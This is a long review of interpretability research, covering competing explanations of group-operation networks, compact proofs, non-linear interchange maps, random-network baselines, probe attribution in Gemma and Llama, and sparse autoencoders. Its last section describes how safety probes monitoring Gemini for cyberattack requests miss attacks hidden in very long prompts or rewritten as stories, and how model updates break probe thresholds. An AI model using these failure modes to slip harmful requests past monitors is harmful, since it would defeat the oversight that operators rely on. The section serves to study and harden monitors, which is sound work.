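The last change reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, so the networks worked better with a non-linear step they had not been trained on. The matrix account does not predict this improvement, but it makes sense if each neuron has to distinguish zero from everything else, because the absolute value is positive whenever the two numbers do not cancel.

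### An account that revises both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied the same networks and concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not shown how the neurons work together. The matrix account does not explain how neurons of this kind could multiply matrices. The coset account does not explain why a neuron's two numbers cancel only for the right products, since many choices of numbers would also cancel for wrong ones. It also leaves the output weights largely unspecified.

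Wu and colleagues found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. For S₅ there are typically five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the matrix for each permutation rearranges them the same way the permutation rearranges the five places. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, and all these neurons share one underlying list of numbers.

We can work through this with three places and the permutations x and y from the earlier example. Give places 1, 2 and 3 the numbers 0, 1 and 3. The neuron for a move from a starting place to a final place takes the number of the place that x moves to the final place. It subtracts the number of the place to which y moves the starting place, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. For the move from 1 to 1, x moves place 3 to place 1 and y moves place 1 to place 2, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2. The nine neurons give these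 outputs:

| | Ends in 1 | Ends in 2 | Ends in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts in 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Starts in 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each candidate answer z consists of three moves, and the output layer subtracts the sum of the outputs for those moves, the penalty, from z's score. The right answer moves 1 to 3, 2 to 2 and 3 to 1, so its penalty is 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. The other five permutations have penalties of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. A wrong answer always has a positive penalty. Before the neurons set negative values to 0, the three differences for any z add up to zero, because each place's number is added once and subtracted once. If z is wrong, some of the differences are not zero, so at least one must be positive.

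Many single neurons in this table output 0 for moves that xy does not make, and only the sum over all of z's moves is reliable. The coset account left out this step.

The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two families of 4 × 4 matrices that cannot be split into smaller ones, and networks learn one far more often than the other. Wu and colleagues point out that the matrices in the common family can rearrange a set of five vectors, while the smallest such set for the rare family has at least ten. A complete circuit therefore needs 25 neurons for the common family and 100 for the rare one.

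### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as the originals. Passing the interventions therefore gave the coset account little support, although failing them could have counted against it. Wu and colleagues needed a harder test, so they used compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced.

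Anyone can find the accuracy of one of these networks by running it on all 14,400 pairs of permutations. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less effort. A compact proof therefore uses the proposed explanation to calculate a minimum accuracy more cheaply than trying every input. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so the program cannot simply trust it. The calculation has four steps:

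1. Build an idealised version of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower limit on how far the idealised network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on how much of this lead the real network could lose, given how far its weights differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss. The real network must be right on all of them.

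Suppose the idealised network always gives the right answer a lead of 10. If the differences between the real network and the idealised one could reduce this lead by at most 4, the real network is certain to be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof no longer guarantees a right answer, although the real network may still give one.

Wu and colleagues' account saves time in the second step. In the three-place example, every choice of x and y gives the same six penalties and only changes which answers receive them. The idealised network therefore has the same lead for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. This shortcut would not exist if the network had memorised the 14,400 answers.

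Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. A proof based on their account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them, and the calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. A proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one does not show that the explanation is false, because the proof may be clumsy. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions they made in formalizing the coset account may have been too pessimistic.

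### Different solutions in different copies

Most of the networks without a good guarantee had a guarantee of 0%, although trying every input confirmed that they were accurate. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many did not fit the new account. In some, the neurons did not share one underlying list of numbers. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, so training had probably reached a poorer solution. Others had no neuron for some pairs of vectors and perhaps used an approximation instead. In total, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the account in one of these ways, and the other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%.

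All 100 networks had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Someone who checked only for these patterns would have concluded that every network worked the same way, but the failed proofs showed which ones did not. The failures also limit what anyone can claim about this task, because the best available account covers only about half of the networks, even though they had the same architecture and training and differed only in their random starting weights.

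Sharma and colleagues found similar differences in their bracket study, where one of the four copies trained on verb agreement had an extra route through its first layer. A researcher who studied only one of the other copies would have missed this route.

Such variety is expected in bracket languages for a mathematical reason. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that two-layer transformers with a very simple first layer can predict brackets optimally at any length if and only if their attention meets a balance condition. Many attention patterns can meet it. After ( [ ], for example, the next closing bracket depends only on the round one, so the completed square pair should not affect the prediction. An attention head could ignore the square pair, or it could attend strongly to both square brackets, as long as what it copies from one cancels what it copies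 from the other.

Only the head that ignores the pair seems to follow a stack. Trained networks could solve the task even though their attention patterns typically did not match the expected stack-like pattern. "Myopic" methods, which examine one component at a time, are misleading here because attention weights alone cannot show whether two contributions cancel. Sharma and colleagues' networks did attend almost entirely to the top bracket, but the task did not require this. Networks encouraged during training to meet the balance condition did better on longer strings.

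### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

These results don't settle whether a trained network has only one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines this question in networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. The researchers trained the networks to compute simple logical functions and searched for explanations in two ways.

In a circuit-first search, researchers look for a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, then work out what each neuron in it computes. In an algorithm-first search, they start from a proposed algorithm and then locate its variables in the network, as in distributed alignment search. In the circuit-first search, an interpretation passed if it assigned each neuron a logical operation that matched its activations. In the algorithm-first search, a location passed if every interchange intervention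 gave the output that the algorithm predicted.

The main example is a network that computes XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. In the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two algorithms:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

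Both algorithms passed every swap, and together they fitted 159 different locations. The search had found 56 possible algorithms, so testing the rest might have added more locations.

These two algorithms give different accounts of the network's intermediate steps. The OR and AND in the first formula have the same values for the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), so the first algorithm no longer distinguishes these inputs after computing those values. The second algorithm still does, because a different half of its formula is true for each input. Both algorithms can still fit one network because a researcher may assign their variables to different neurons, or to different ranges of the same neurons' activations.

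The totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. A working circuit may still work with one unimportant connection added, and that version is counted separately. The researchers also count two explanations as incompatible when they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that would not matter for many purposes. But preferring simple explanations did not narrow the choice to one in these experiments.

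The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid location. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

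Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. A network that computes more functions probably has less spare capacity. This gives some hope that networks with many tasks have fewer explanations, but the networks tested still had far more than one.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In the XOR experiment, the researchers matched variables to groups of neurons in a fairly simple way. Distributed alignment search first rotates the activations, and a more general method could apply any reversible function to them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing any reversible function makes the test meaningless. Under certain assumptions, some such function makes every interchange intervention match, for any network and any algorithm proposed for its task.

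The two-bit network, which holds (a, b) and outputs a, shows how this can happen. Suppose someone claims that it first computes c = a XOR b and then outputs c XOR b. This formula gives the right output because the two uses of b cancel, but nothing in the network computes c. The map from (a, b) to (a XOR b, b) is reversible, so we can still do the usual swap. With (1,0) as the base input and (1,1) as the source, the map gives (1,0) and (0,1). Copying the first number from the source into the base gives (0,0), which the reverse map turns into a = 0 and b = 0, so the network outputs 0. The proposed algorithm also predicts 0, because c is now 0 and b is still 0.

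The same holds for every pair of inputs, so this false account has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. No rotation could reach 100%. When both inputs have a = 1 but different values of b, the algorithm predicts 0 whichever input is the base. If a swap along a rotated direction lowers the first unit when one input is the base, it raises that unit when the other is, so the swap cannot produce 0 both times.

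The general proof uses a similar trick. It assumes that every layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart, so the map can recover the input and calculate any variable from it. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that produces it, so the map can turn any swapped combination into a state that gives the required answer. The other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers, and that the network solves the task.

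Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps could be learned in practice. They found that a network can appear to implement an algorithm for a task even when it cannot do the task. They used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on the indirect object task. Their algorithm has a variable for whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a non-linear map fitted the algorithm to models of every size. The fit reached 100% even on models with random weights, so the map must have supplied the computation those models lacked.

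Sutter and colleagues also repeated Geiger and colleagues' experiment, which used distributed alignment search on the equality of two pairs of objects. With a linear map, accuracy for the equality variables fell in the third layer, which suggested that the network had finished using them. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. Accuracy for one algorithm, which stores the first object, stayed near 50% with every map they tried. They attribute this to the maps being too small, since the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists.

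### Restricting the map

Researchers had the same worry about probes. Before the swap, the map above does the same calculation that the non-linear XOR probe did on the two-bit layer. Interventions don't avoid the problem when the map is powerful enough, even though they test the network's output, because the map can also set the activations to values that produce the predicted output.

The usual reply is that researchers should restrict the map, just as they restrict probes. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they suggest weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. They acknowledge that nobody has found a principled way to do this, and that the debate over probes didn't settle the question either, despite the use of control tasks and description lengths.

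Some evidence favours linear maps. As the largest Pythia model learned the indirect object task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. The linear map was therefore a much better reflection of what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the conclusion.

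Testing the map on new cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on some names and tested it on others, the map failed, which suggests it had memorised facts about particular names. But maps can generalise to new inputs of a familiar kind, including in random networks, so success on held-out data does not rule out a false account.

Restricting the map is necessary but does not guarantee a unique explanation. The XOR network had 159 valid locations without any elaborate map, and the subspace-patching illusion also arises with linear directions.

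### Comparing a trained network with random ones

A simple way to check many of these methods is to run them on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should test whether their methods also produce explanations for networks that have learned nothing.

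To do this, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two of 100 random networks match it, p is 3/101, or about 0.03.

The researchers tried this on BERT with probes for whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT, though later layers came closer. Random layers can preserve information about which words a review contains, and those words are often enough to tell whether it is positive or negative. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random versions.

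Even with a result like this, the other layers may still contain the information. The word embeddings already carry much information about parts of speech, so the test measures what training added. Different comparisons suit other claims. For instance, randomising only one block can show whether a result depends on what that block learned, and shuffling the labels can show how much a probe achieves by chance.

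The non-linear maps for Pythia would fail a comparison with random networks, since they fit random models perfectly. But the comparison would not have settled the dispute over permutations. The coset pattern appears during training, so it would easily pass, and the matrix pattern probably would too. Comparing with random networks can reveal that a method finds the same explanation everywhere, but it can't help choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network and not the random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats passing this test as a minimal requirement.

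It also distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may pass the tests, each with a different remedy. Probes and similar methods often have too few constraints, so many models fit the same data. Restricting the permitted explanations helps. Causal methods more often encounter networks with several mechanisms, each sufficient by itself to produce the behavior. Researchers then need to test the network more stringently, usually with more specific interventions.

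The network that outputs the larger of two copies of a is a simple example. If the test is only whether part of the network gives the right answers by itself, either copy passes. But when a is 0, setting either copy to 1 changes the output to 1. An explanation that includes only one copy cannot predict the effect of setting the other, so this extra intervention leaves only the explanation that includes both. As long as some explanation predicts every test result exactly, adding tests can rule out rival explanations but never create new ones.

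### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers think we do not need a single explanation. Physicists can describe a moving object with forces or with energies, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* similarly cites two formulations of mechanics that make identical predictions. If an explanation lets us predict what a network will do and change its behaviour, it may not matter that another does too. The reply to Makelov and colleagues on subspace patching partly relies on this view, since a direction that reliably changes the output is useful even if the network does not normally use it.

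An explanation that lets us predict and control a network is enough for many purposes, but only within the range where someone has tested it. The two XOR formulas agree on all four inputs, and each correctly predicts the swaps for its own variables, so someone who only wants to change the network's answer could use either. But explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on others, and we may need an explanation most when the training changes or a new kind of input appears. The direction found by subspace patching has a similar weakness. We can use it to control the output, but monitoring it would reveal little if the network normally sends the information another way.

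A claim about a network's intermediate steps, such as that it computes OR before XOR, requires more evidence, and the success of the other formula counts against it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that even realists, who believe that each network implements a particular algorithm, need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Without such evidence, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that passed instead of choosing one.

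The history of the permutation networks suggests that better tests can reduce the number of explanations that pass. The matrix and coset accounts seemed to be rivals while researchers tested them mainly on the patterns that each had predicted. Once Wu and colleagues required an account to guarantee the network's accuracy, they had to explain how all the neurons fit together, and they found that the same circuit produces both patterns. Their account gave such a guarantee for only about half of the networks, and nobody has yet shown that it is the only one that could.

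## Whether results from small networks hold in language models

Even small networks trained on the same task can solve it in different ways. A language model learns many tasks at once, and nobody can list the correct intermediate variables for most of them, so findings from small networks may not apply to it.

One reason to expect results from small networks to hold in language models is that transformers of every size read the residual stream through linear maps. Saurez and colleagues base their argument for linear probes on these maps, and they tested one of its consequences in language models. If "France" has its own direction, the activations for the word should resemble those for "the country of the Eiffel Tower" more than those for phrases about other countries. This was true in 91.5% of the attention heads in LLaMA3-8B, and in 86% to 98% for animals, cartoon characters and emotions.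 These results show that the directions tend to agree, but not that everything the model represents about France lies along one of them.

Small networks also provide an answer key. Without one, researchers cannot count how often a probe or a circuit search is wrong.

Results from small networks may not hold in language models, mainly because a small network trained on one narrow task has few features to represent relative to its dimensions. The two-bit network could give each bit its own direction, so removing b left a untouched. Researchers think that a language model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. Suppose three features share two units, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second feature is present, a probe along the first direction reads −0.5 instead of 0. Removing the first direction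 also lowers the reading for the second feature from 1 to 0.75. Reading and removing a feature are therefore both less precise than in the two-bit network.

Narrow tasks also often have one precise solution, such as adding numbers by rotating around a circle, but there is probably no such formula for continuing a newspaper article.

### What could carry over

A specific circuit is the result least likely to carry over to language models, since even small networks learn different circuits for modular addition under different training settings. One exception is the two-head circuit that completes A B C A B with C, which led to work on similar heads in language models. Barez and colleagues include that work in their history of the field.

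A method's reliability has to be measured again on the larger model. Distributed alignment search matched an algorithm perfectly on a small equality task, but it did no better than other methods at finding a carry variable when Gemma-2 added two-digit numbers. Circuit probing gave plausible results on grammar in GPT-2, but there was no known algorithm to check them against.

Warnings about inference carry over best, because a single counterexample can justify them. The two-bit network shows that probe accuracy alone cannot establish that a model, whatever its size, uses the information the probe detects. But we can't tell from this example how often probes detect unused information in language models. Several studies from 2026 have looked for cases.

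### Tracing a probe's score in Gemma

Nanda and colleagues traced a linear probe's score in Othello-GPT back to the parts of the network that produced it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, do the same in language models with a method called Concept-Targeted Attribution.

The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a model trained to imitate the network's MLPs. It turns each MLP's input into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and predicts each MLP's output as a weighted sum of features from that layer and earlier ones. Researchers then fix the attention patterns and other non-linear steps at the values they take on a given prompt. This makes each feature's effect on later features linear, so researchers can graph these effects and keep the features that account for most of the effect on a chosen target.

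The target is normally the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues replace it with the probe's score

S = θ·x

where x is the residual stream at the prompt's last token and θ is the probe's direction. For toxicity, θ points from the average activation for inoffensive sentences to the average for toxic ones. They trace the score at the layer where it rises most steeply, which for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B is layer 22 of 26. The probe is 90% accurate there.

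They built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token, then ablated features according to which graph contained them.

| Features ablated in Gemma-2-2B | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
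| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity result explains where much of the probe's signal comes from. About 190 features found only in the probe's graph supply 60% of the score. The model chooses the same next token without them, so the result does not show that the model uses this signal to choose that token. The model might use it for later words, or on prompts where it has to decide whether to refuse. Ablation could also have changed the token's probability without changing which token was most likely.

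Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate circuits. This conclusion is too strong, partly because their way of sorting the features favours it. A feature with a large effect on the next token would normally appear in the token's graph, so they could not count it as belonging only to the probe's graph. The two graphs share roughly 166 features, nearly half of the probe's graph, and removing these lowered the toxicity score even further and changed 38% of the tokens.

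The separation is even weaker for truthfulness. Features found only in the probe's graph supply 29% of the score, and removing them changes a quarter of the tokens. Removing the shared features eliminates 93% of the score. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking a fact relies partly on the same mechanisms as generating text.

In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10 and changed no tokens. Removing the features found only in the token's graph changed every token and left the score at 0.43. The main toxicity result therefore held, although removing the shared features raised the score, unlike in Gemma. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate at the chosen layer, barely better than guessing. About 11 features appeared only in its graph, and removing them had no effect. The probe detected so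 little signal that this result neither supports nor contradicts the one in Gemma.

The graphs are more useful for showing what a probe detects. Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on toxic sentences and polite versions of them, so that it would detect harmful intent instead of keywords. But two features from the first layer carry most of its signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to expletives and slurs. A polite rewrite removes such words, so the probe can do well by recognising them. It might miss a politely worded threat, although Palit and colleagues did not test this. Similarly, one of the main features behind the truthfulness probe responds to place names, probably because many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country.

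These graphs depend on the transcoder's imitation of the network, which can leave out intermediate steps, as it did on the small logical task. Nobody knows the correct steps for toxicity in Gemma, so the same mistake could go unnoticed there.

### Readable directions with different effects

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the features most closely aligned with it may not cause the effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* tests this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which the researchers told to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by the alignment |w·dᵢ| between the probe's direction w and the feature's direction dᵢ, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much a small change in each feature would affect the answer.

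Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing 54 shared features changed 27% of the answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds and somewhat larger sets, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%. The probe-only features affected the probe's reading much more than the shared features did.

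The shared features had a built-in advantage, since the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The small effect of the features most aligned with the probe is more informative. Feature i contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's reading, where fᵢ is the feature's value, but the alignment ranking ignores fᵢ, so a top-ranked feature can be zero on every statement and contribute nothing. When the researchers chose 16 features by a method that took these values into account, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. Part of the gap therefore comes from a poor way of picking features from a probe, and the probe's direction may still be important.

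Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without improving accuracy.

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on both images and text use directions associated with images when they reason about text alone. For each model, they took the direction between its average activations for text and for images. They then removed it during spatial tasks, such as following a route described in words, and logical tasks, such as evaluating "true and not false".

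In Chameleon-7B, a probe on this direction worked best at the layer where removing the direction had the most selective effect. Removing it there cut accuracy on routes by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, reduced accuracy on routes by 2 points.

The result was different in BAGEL, a model with one path for understanding images and another for generating them, both feeding into the same language model. A probe on the understanding path's direction was 73% accurate, well above probes on random directions. But removing that direction did not harm spatial tasks more than logical ones, while partly removing the generation path's direction harmed spatial tasks by 16.8 points more.

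The understanding path therefore contains readable information without a matching causal effect, but the model may still use that information. The path's direction is close to the one in which the activations vary most, so it probably overlaps with a lot of other information. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 dimensions from this path, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 on the others. Because accuracy fell on both, this result doesn't show whether the model uses the spatial information. The generation path's direction is not purely spatial either, since partly removing it also cut accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems by 53.6 points.

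A direction may also seem unused because researchers estimated it badly. In the larger Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first estimated the direction without running real images through the model, and removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. When they estimated it again from real images, removing it harmed spatial tasks 33.2 points more than logical ones. The first linear probes of Othello-GPT had a similar problem.

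### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes as detectors

Many practical uses only require detecting a property reliably. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help with this. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising headlines from a newspaper's front page, and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they chose up to 128 features whose average values differed most between the two answers, then fitted a linear classifier to them.

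They compared a practitioner who could choose only among ordinary methods with one who could also choose SAE probes. Each picked the method that did best on validation data for each task. With plenty of training data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on the test data, on average, than the first. SAE probes also didn't help when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

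On eight tasks with altered inputs, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary linear probes, although one might expect interpretable features to cope better with new kinds of input. One feature was described as detecting mentions of living rooms, with no indication that this depended on the language. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

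How well SAE probes compare with ordinary probes depends on how good the ordinary probes are. SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token in 19.6% of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues added ordinary probes that also used the whole text, the proportion fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that more favourable results from other studies need not contradict these, because the studies also use different features, classifiers and baselines.

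Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that someone would repeat their test on networks whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) comes close by using artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, so the advantage of probes over SAEs in language models also held here. However, the probes were given a label for every feature, while the SAE had to find the features without labels, so the test gives little evidence about how well SAEs discover features.

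*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for caution by reporting that SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random values did only 3 to 8% worse than fully trained ones when a probe could use five features. Newer designs give little reason to be less cautious. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes one that clearly beats earlier SAEs on a standard benchmark but improves on them only marginally on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues.

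SAE features can still help researchers find flaws in a dataset. In a task that involved telling human text from AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature that did well responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often ended with a space. They found the same flaw with an ordinary linear probe by running it on other text and looking at where it responded most.

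### Monitors that need no explanation

AI companies already use probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes it now runs in Gemini. The monitored model already computes the activations that a probe reads, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to check each prompt. In one arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a language model. This gave a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide error bars.

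A monitor can do its job whether or not the model uses the information being monitored. For example, a probe for the idle bit b would monitor b perfectly. This is the strongest argument for what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, which they distinguish from trying to understand a network's mechanisms completely. In this view, a monitor should be judged by what it catches, what it costs and how often it raises a false alarm.

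Critics can reply that a monitor nobody understands may fail when its inputs change. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, and the probes failed badly on attacks hidden in very long prompts, mostly computer code. They also had a language model rewrite attacks as parts of a story.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
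| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to check | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose each token of a 50-token attack scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is 4.5, well above a threshold of zero. In a 900,000-token prompt it is about −1, so the probe misses the attack. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but this was not enough. Kramár and colleagues fixed most of the problem by scoring short windows of text and taking the highest score. Taking the highest score risks false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to score above the threshold. Another of their probes, which took the highest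 single-token score, flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

The repair required understanding the probe's formula, but not any circuit in Gemini. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. Neither method solved rewritten attacks. The language model also missed a fifth of those, so probes are not the only monitors that fail on unfamiliar inputs.

A change to the model can also break a monitor. Suppose an update raises every prompt's score by 2. Harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC stays the same, but many harmless prompts may now cross the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares ways of catching such failures. Checking the ranking of prompts missed most of the damaging updates, while measuring the false alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of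 them. Testing can therefore catch this kind of failure too without an explanation of the model.

But tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be detecting malicious content. It could have learned a shortcut that works on the test data. The features behind the toxicity probe suggest that tracing a probe's score could expose such a shortcut before anyone collects the examples on which it fails. Tracing is expensive, however. Palit and colleagues report that few researchers have used cross-layer transcoders since Anthropic's original work, because of the cost of training them. The main techniques that Kramár and colleagues describe all work without a circuit: better probe designs, automated searches for such designs, repeated training with different seeds, and help from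 a language model in uncertain cases.
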